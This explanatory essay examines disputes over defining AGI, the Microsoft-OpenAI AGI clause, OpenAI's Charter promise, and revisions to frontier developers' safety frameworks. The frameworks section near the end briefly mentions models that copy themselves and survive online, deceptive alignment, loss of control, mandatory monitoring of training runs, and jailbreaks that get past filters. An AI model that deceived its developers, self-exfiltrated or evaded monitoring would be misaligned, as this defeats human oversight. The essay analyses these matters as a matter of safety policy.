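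Astra's efficiency at ARC Prize's games, counted in moves, doesn't settle whether it meets the foundation's definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can acquire. Astra also looks far less efficient than a human when efficiency is measured in money. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session, whereas Astra's best run over the hidden games cost almost $19,000. The human figure covers only energy, while Astra's is a commercial price, and the sets of games differ in size, but these differences don't come close to explaining the gap.

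Judged against top experts in virtually every field, Astra's record is very uneven. It has contributed to frontier research in mathematics. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. But Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects, and 37.1% on the biology test GeneBench Pro. Some of the shortfall may come from faulty questions, as it did in FrontierMath, and OpenAI gives no scores for top experts. Even so, results this uneven are poor support for a claim about virtually all cognitive tasks.

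Astra meets Chen and colleagues' standard easily, since they had already accepted weaker models.

| Definition | Compared with | Does Astra qualify? | What nobody has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, not narrow (early 2000s) | Single-purpose programs | Yes, if feelings aren't required | A test for feelings |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | People at work | Not shown | Results against workers in most occupations |
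| DeepMind's "competent" level (2023) | The median skilled person | Arguable | Percentiles for a wide range of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | A well-educated adult | Unknown | A score for Astra, as of the August 2026 list |
| ARC Prize | Human learners | In its games, yes; in general, not shown | Learning efficiency for most human skills |
| AI Futures' expert milestone | Top experts | Very probably not | Top experts' scores on the same tests |
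| Chen and colleagues (2026) | People in general, then experts | Yes | Nothing essential |

Almost all the differences in the table come from whom Astra has to beat, at how many tasks, and with what help, rather than from disagreement about what it can do. The choice of definition mattered less before systems' abilities were this uneven. Toner observes that if AI had improved smoothly, like a child moving up through school, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

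### The declarations of 2026

Earlier in 2026, Brockman had described himself as "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do with a computer. At Astra's launch he told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), but left users to decide whether Astra itself was AGI. In the Stratechery interview, recorded shortly before the launch, he said the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

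These statements are hard to check. Brockman did not apply the Charter's definition, and his earlier standard, nearly any intellectual task on a computer, was already narrower than the Charter's "most economically valuable work" if physical work counts. Astra earned less than three-quarters of the available credit on OSWorld, although people might not get full marks either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the declaration came ahead of a planned stock market listing, which is a reason to ask for better evidence, though he may still be right.

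OpenAI's own tables also show Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scoring higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, by 65.0% to 57.2%, and on a broad index of abilities by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If Astra counts as AGI because of its broad ability, then Fable 5.1, which was released two days earlier, arguably does too.

Before Astra existed, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in a podcast interview that AGI had already arrived. His definition was modest and required only an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, even if the app is popular only briefly. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

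One hit app would be weak evidence of general ability, because it could come from luck. If 100,000 agents each had a one in 100,000 chance of producing such an app, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. On 6 September, three days after Astra's launch, Huang posted "AGI has arrived", this time without a definition.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees with this criticism of Huang but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It objects that he helped write the ten-ability definition and then switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

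The charge would be serious if Astra had scored 100% under the definition Marcus signed. Astra has no score, so he could dispute Huang's claim using that definition alone. If he prefers the list in the bet, he should explain what the ten abilities miss. He has other objections that don't depend on either list. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he said that language models often fail outside the kind of material they were trained on, a problem he first wrote about in 1998, and that people overrate them because of the ELIZA effect. He added that general intelligence may not be the right goal at present. His favorite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

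Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet or use so much computing power. This is close to Chollet's argument about efficiency. But Bach also says the system he has in mind would be more compact than people, less well read, and better at learning and reasoning. People would fail that test by definition, so it cannot be a requirement for general intelligence, though it can describe a better kind of AI.

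An academic told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that they did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because there was "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold judgment on whether Astra is AGI.

The comment by Chen and colleagues drew a different kind of objection. They criticize skeptics who respond to each success by predicting failure just beyond what machines have done, which is a fair description of a receding definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, criticizes their question and their shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A person can have general intelligence without outperforming anybody at work, so Chen and colleagues could be right about Astra even if it doesn't meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

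### Higher standards, lower standards and new words

The AI effect alone would have made definitions of AGI steadily harder to meet, but only some have become so. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's article that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or ask whether the system is conscious or has a soul. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig declared that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had trained them to do. He treats generality as separate from level of intelligence, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but barely articulate. On his account, anyone who now requires superhuman ability for AGI is judging level of intelligence instead of generality.

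Other definitions have become easier to meet. Dropping physical work from the definition removed a large obstacle, and Huang's app criterion removed most of the rest. Musser remarks that AI companies, which were once told after each advance that it wasn't real intelligence, are now trying to erase the boundary between machine and human. Easier definitions also mislead people, because most listeners have never heard of them and will still take "AGI has arrived" to mean that machines can do almost anything a person can.

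Definitions can also vary within one company. Toner quotes Google DeepMind defining AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at *most* cognitive tasks, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, defining it as AI with *all* the cognitive capabilities humans have. OpenAI uses the Charter's wording in one place and "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" in another. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. Brockman, who had once expected a point that everyone would recognize, said much the same at Astra's launch. That may be an accurate lesson from experience, but it also means that no event could prove either man wrong about the date.

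A third group has dropped the term "AGI". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "powerful AI" and writes of "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. His definition could include a system that is brilliant at science and useless at most other jobs, but, as Todd objects, it doesn't indicate beforehand which systems would have such effects.

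Toner suggests "superintelligence" for people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. She admits the word is just as fuzzy, but recommends it because it still refers to something far from current systems. By that reasoning, it will need replacing too if AI continues to improve. For people who expect a sudden change, she recommends naming the milestone they think will cause it, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. A claim about such a milestone is specific enough to be proven wrong.

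### No destination, or a vague one

One explanation for this disagreement is that "AGI" never referred to anything definite. Bender argues this about "AI" as a whole. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues more narrowly that AGI marks no sudden change in what AI systems are like or in their effects. On this view, if AGI were so momentous, it should be obvious when somebody has built it. A company's declaration that it has built AGI would then have no consequences for businesses, policymakers or safety.

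The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offers another explanation. He compares AGI to a vaguely named destination, which is clear enough from far away but disputed on arrival. An earlier essay, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, gives a similar example. Friends who live far from New York can agree to holiday there and book flights, because the name is specific enough for that. As they get closer, they discover that some meant the state and others the city, Brooklyn, or a particular theater on Broadway. Toner describes AGI as a cloud of related ideas that looks like a point from a distance, and says today's best systems have now entered it.

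The essay about New York also treats the disagreement itself as a sign that AGI is near. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because people would also disagree about a word that referred to nothing. The timing is more informative. For years hardly anyone claimed that AGI existed, and then, by Toner's count, serious people claimed it in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, all before the declarations about Astra. If Irving's account is right, we should expect a change like this as systems approach the disputed area. Supporters of the other account can reply that far more money and attention now depend on the word, which would also lead to more claims.

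The results for Astra fit Irving's explanation better. People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI can mostly agree that it is closer than GPT-4, and that GPT-4 was closer than Deep Blue. They can also name the tasks they disagree about. They could not agree this much about direction if the term had no meaning. Irving's analogy works less well for people who think AGI requires feelings or consciousness, since a more capable system may be no closer to having either.

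If "AGI" is only vague, as Irving suggests, the range of disputed meanings stays fixed, and the argument will end once systems have met every definition in that range. If the argument continues after systems have met every definition written down in advance, people must be changing the definition. In October 2026 systems had not met all of those definitions, so vagueness and changing definitions were both still possible explanations for much of the dispute.

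Neither matters much while "AGI" only names a general goal, but problems start when someone promises to do something once it is achieved, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they used the term in a contract.

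## Promises and contracts that depended on the word AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Excluding AGI let the nonprofit-controlled OpenAI raise money for computing power without selling the system it had been founded to build. In 2023, the finance columnist Matt Levine imagined this arrangement ending with OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, paying its investors the capped return they had agreed to and saying "bye".

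### The clause in Microsoft's contract

If OpenAI had declared AGI, it could have kept its best systems to itself instead of letting Microsoft continue to sell them. In *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, Nolan (2025) writes that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration based on one high-performing model. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to lower the standard for AGI, and Microsoft had one to raise it, whatever either company believed about intelligence.

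In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this test was added to a requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

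The profit condition makes little sense as a test of ability, since a system that could do every job in the world would fail it if OpenAI gave the system away. But it protected Microsoft by preventing OpenAI from ending the license before its systems could earn what the investors were owed. OpenAI still had reason to want an early finding of AGI, and Microsoft a late one. Because the condition referred to the "ability" to earn the money, OpenAI might also have used a forecast to argue that a new model met it. That may be why Microsoft still worried about a premature declaration.

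OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so even with profits of $20 billion a year from then on, it would not have earned $100 billion until the end of 2033. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, the definition would have mattered much less than the attention it received suggested. The companies were reportedly already considering removing the clause.

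Microsoft and OpenAI kept the AGI clause for the time being but changed who decided whether AGI had been reached. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would expire after 2030 in any case. Microsoft would keep its license to models and products, which now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. OpenAI had thus given up the central part of the 2019 exclusion, which had withheld such models from Microsoft.

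It was still in OpenAI's interest for the panel to verify AGI early, while Microsoft mostly benefited from a delay. With revenue payments of $5 billion a year, for example, Microsoft would lose $15 billion if the panel verified AGI at the start of 2027 instead of the start of 2030. Until OpenAI declared AGI, the contract limited the computing power Microsoft could use to pursue AGI with OpenAI's technology. This gave Microsoft a small reason to prefer an early declaration, though the limit was far above the size of any system then in use.

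The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI. It had no announced power to act if OpenAI declared AGI too late or not at all, but OpenAI had little financial reason to wait. Nolan calls the panel a win for Microsoft.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin of billion-dollar deals* points out that neither company published the panel's members or criteria. The criteria could have decided whether a system counted as AGI. Nolan, for example, describes OpenAI's definition as covering most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks, a limit that the Charter doesn't contain and that would bring AGI much closer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that for his company to claim an AGI milestone would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI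 had also written in March 2025 that it had come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, a gradual view that is hard to apply to a contract in which payments stop on a particular day.

On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it and Microsoft jointly stated that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies still had the same interests in when AGI would be declared. Outsiders learned little from the statement because they could not tell whether the definition still included the $100 billion test.

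Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop sharing its revenue with OpenAI. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied.

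Under the announced terms, neither company stands to gain from an early or late declaration of AGI, and both can plan around the revenue share ending in 2030. Under the previous terms, from October, a verified AGI in 2027 would have ended the revenue share, but without verification it had no announced end date.

If OpenAI had formally declared AGI under the October terms when it launched Astra four months later, the panel would have had to rule on the claim, with billions of dollars at stake. Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, but neither company announced that his remark changed what they owed each other.

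### The claim that GPT-4 was AGI

In February 2024, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, asked a California state court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. If the court had agreed, Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's best model at the time. GPT-4 was AGI in the old sense of being general rather than narrow, but it fell far short of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Musk withdrew the complaint that June and sued in federal court in August.

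The federal case went to trial on other grounds. According to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million, then attaching a for-profit business to the nonprofit behind his back. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense, but left the jury to decide whether it had helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors.

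The trial began on 27 April 2026, the day OpenAI announced the amended agreement with Microsoft. On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late. Local News Matters explains that these claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and that the claim against Microsoft failed with them. The judge accepted the finding and immediately dismissed the claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

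The verdict therefore did not settle whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but an appeal would first have to address the timing of Musk's lawsuit.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a promise that also depends on the word "AGI", but no other company signed it. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

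The example improves on the vague word "close" by giving a probability, but "success" still means building AGI, so a forecaster has to choose a definition before estimating anything. Even forecasters who share a definition can easily disagree about whether the condition is met. Suppose one gives a rival project a 30% chance of succeeding in any given year, if it hasn't succeeded already. The chance within two years is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, which meets the condition. If another forecaster puts the yearly chance at 25%, the two-year chance is 44%, which doesn't. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within five percentage points, least of all for a competitor whose research is secret.

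OpenAI can also avoid the promise without disputing the forecast. The rival has to come close *before* OpenAI does, so if two companies are about level, each can say the other isn't ahead. The promise applies most clearly when OpenAI has fallen behind and admits it. OpenAI would also have to accept that the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the Charter gives no test for either.

By September 2026 there was a serious case that much of the condition had been met. If Astra was AGI, then Anthropic, a rival that emphasizes safety, very probably had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and may already have done so with Claude Fable 5.1. It is much less clear whether Anthropic was first, because release dates don't show when a company built a system or expected to succeed. OpenAI has not publicly named any project that meets the condition.

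The main public dispute over OpenAI's founding promises was about its restructuring, not about whether a rival had come close to AGI. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on serious misconceptions about its charitable focus and its continuing commitment to its founding principles. This defense was general, and OpenAI did not explain in it how it would decide that a rival was close to AGI. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, opponents of the restructuring quoted Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", which is the idea behind the promise to assist a rival.

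The promise once had some legal force. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, the operating agreement of OpenAI's former for-profit company placed the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. But requiring management to put the Charter first doesn't establish when a rival is close to AGI, and it gives the rival no obvious way to demand help. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced that company with a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation.

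OpenAI has not announced that it has withdrawn the promise, which was still in the Charter on its website on 24 June 2026. But its newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the Microsoft amendment, leaves the promise out. Altman writes that there will be periods when OpenAI needs "to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Companies can collaborate while still competing, and Altman does not say what would start such a period.

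Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, heads the comparison with the claim that OpenAI will no longer step aside. This goes further than Altman, who neither repeats nor revokes the promise. He also writes that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, but a reader of both documents can't tell whether this principle has changed. As of late 2026, the promise is best described as never formally withdrawn, never applied, and missing from OpenAI's latest account of its principles.

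### Whether a safety promise can do without the word

Microsoft and OpenAI made their contract workable by replacing "AGI" with dates and a cap. The father who promised his daughter a bicycle when she was tall could likewise promise it for her twelfth birthday, which would leave them nothing to argue about. A date works well if the only problem is when to hand something over. But if the frame is unsafe for a rider under 150 centimetres, a date doesn't help, because she may still be too short at twelve.

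A promise to stop a dangerous race is like the second case. OpenAI could promise to stop competing on 1 January 2028, and everyone would know when the day came, but it might be years too early or years too late. The promise is useful only if it takes effect when AI is close to some level of ability, so it has to refer to that level somehow.

The contract was also easier to change because Microsoft and OpenAI each had to agree to the new terms and could ask for something in return. The people the Charter's promise was meant to protect had no veto over changes to it. If OpenAI rewrites the promise by itself, a clearer version may simply commit the company to less.

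A developer can still replace the word "AGI" with a measurement. Altman and Brockman proposed this on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better prediction. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words.

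Two companies can argue indefinitely about whether a model is AGI, but they can both calculate its perplexity if they agree on the text and the method. However, a developer could make a model much more dangerous without improving its predictions of text, by giving it new tools or training it to break into computers. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations and base the first threshold's criteria on whether people can still monitor what models do. The terms "monitor" and "adequate safeguards" also have borderline cases. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI acknowledges that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

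The proposal also allows the limits to rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The companies would need to record their reasons for each increase so that others could tell a legitimate revision from one made just to avoid reaching the limit.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI offered to leave the race and help whoever was ahead, whereas under its new plan many companies would keep competing under common rules. Nobody would have to decide who is closest to AGI, and no company would have to give up its business. OpenAI argues that shared rules would also protect cautious companies, and says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

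But the rules don't exist yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post gives no figure for the first limit and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement in 2025, so Microsoft was able to get an independent panel to check a declaration that could cost it billions.

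## How developers' definitions of dangerous capability have changed

AI developers had begun writing capability thresholds for their own models three years before Altman and Brockman proposed shared ones. They publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that link levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve such frameworks, from companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The three oldest frameworks belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

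For each rule in these frameworks, the developer describes an ability, chooses tests for it, and states what it will do if a model has it. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, for example, covers the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic runs evaluations to look for this ability. If a model has it, Anthropic's response includes filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

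The evaluations are indirect, because nobody can safely test whether a novice with a chatbot would build a weapon, so developers try to leave a margin for error. Google DeepMind, for instance, sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to flag a model that might reach that level before its next full assessment. A developer can change the ability a rule covers, the test for that ability or the consequence of reaching it, without changing the other two. It might do so to avoid the consequence or because it believes it got the rule wrong.

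### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards, and placed the models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it seemed too far from existing systems, but promised to define tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below. The company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI.

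Anthropic first changed the thresholds in October 2024. Until then, a model that could copy itself and survive online without human help would have been placed at ASL-3. Under version 2.0, this ability would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the original choice was "motivated by an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought such a model needed ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research.

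The same version changed the tests. Anthropic stopped fixing them in advance, saying that they could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required. Instead it would have to argue that each model was far enough below every threshold. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses under the first version, all of which it considered minor. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms). Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic gave its reasons, which may be good ones, only after finding that it couldn't keep its own rules. It said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and that nobody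 could yet calculate such a margin with confidence.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into a lower one, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, and a higher one, the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It withdrew its promise to define the next level's tests in time, because dangerous abilities do not naturally emerge in groups. Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

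Two months later Anthropic changed one footnote on which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier text exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 exempted any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic argued that the safeguard did not fit the threat, because the danger at this level came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak (wording a request to get past the filters) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights.

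This argument has a gap, because one employee who leaked the weights could give many people a model without safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends extra protection against insider threats for models at a similar weapons threshold, and notes that releasing the weights may let people remove every safeguard. Anthropic could reply that such a leak is very unlikely, but its changelog contains no estimate of the probability.

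Anthropic had still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite that separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the others can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

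In the rewritten policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

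The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, and pausing shrinks that lead. If Anthropic is six months ahead and stops while its rivals continue at the same pace, its obligation to wait runs out in less than six months, whether or not the model is safe by then. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic fears most. In April 2026 the company added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, but this doesn't oblige it to pause, which is why the earlier commitment mattered.

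The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This complaint about trust would stand even if Anthropic is right about competition. The company already had competitors in 2023, so it could have attached the same condition from the start. Its chief executive has since hardened the position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although it also proposes legal speed limits and says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe AI could be built safely.

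In the rewrite, Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need, an independent reviewer must see the full version and comment publicly.

Anthropic now has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training. CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, and carry out the whole project from design to release. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". CB-2 covers smaller groups than the 2025 threshold for state weapons programs, since a team with a few million dollars might be enough,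 but it requires the model to contribute more, so it is hard to say which is stricter. Neither current threshold covers nuclear or radiological weapons, which the 2025 thresholds did.

The AI research threshold has changed most often. Anthropic now considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, for example, it would have to grow 81-fold (nine times nine). This is a higher standard than doubling what each researcher gets done, since twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Version 3.0 could be read either way, and Anthropic chose the stricter reading in April.

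In July, version 3.4 specified when AI counts as having doubled the pace of progress. The doubling must now hold against both the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest pace it has sustained without it. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools restore it. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count because the threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway improvement, and progress that has not sped up may continue at the same pace. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

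### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a draft that tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It graded each one Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could go on developing it only if the risk was High or below.

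The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps only two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open up entirely new ones. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a High model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many heavily defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

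OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Dropping the Low and Medium levels removed a public signal, because a move from Low to Medium had shown outsiders that a model was getting closer to High. The change did not by itself affect what OpenAI could release.

OpenAI's safety framework now tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It no longer tracks persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had stopped seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI gave a narrower explanation, saying that the framework was for severe harms of a specific kind and that persuasion did not meet the criteria.

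Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he grants that society as a whole has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but denies that this excuses OpenAI. He points to the company's 2023 definition of Critical persuasion, under which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. Such a model could plainly cause severe harm. OpenAI's reason better justifies dropping the lower levels of persuasion than dropping Critical, so the company could have kept Critical and dropped the rest.

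OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet regulatory obligations, has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out the same four risks. OpenAI therefore assesses manipulation again, but regulators have more influence than the company over what this framework contains.

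According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not increase. OpenAI added this provision ten months before Anthropic made its pause conditional on competitors.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI was therefore rewriting the framework, and that it had made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% more computing. OpenAI was adding precautions because it had learned that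 a model could become dangerous during training and testing, well before its release.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the original subjects as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The second version, in February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The third, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind has since expanded biosecurity to include chemical,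 radiological and nuclear threats, while Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped radiological and nuclear threats from their main thresholds. Autonomy no longer has its own heading in Google DeepMind's framework.

A developer can add a harm to its framework without setting a usable threshold for it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes its manipulation level as exploratory. A model reaches this level by substantially and systematically changing people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale." The cybersecurity level uses the same phrase. Because "severe" is vague, assessors may disagree about whether a borderline model has reached either level.

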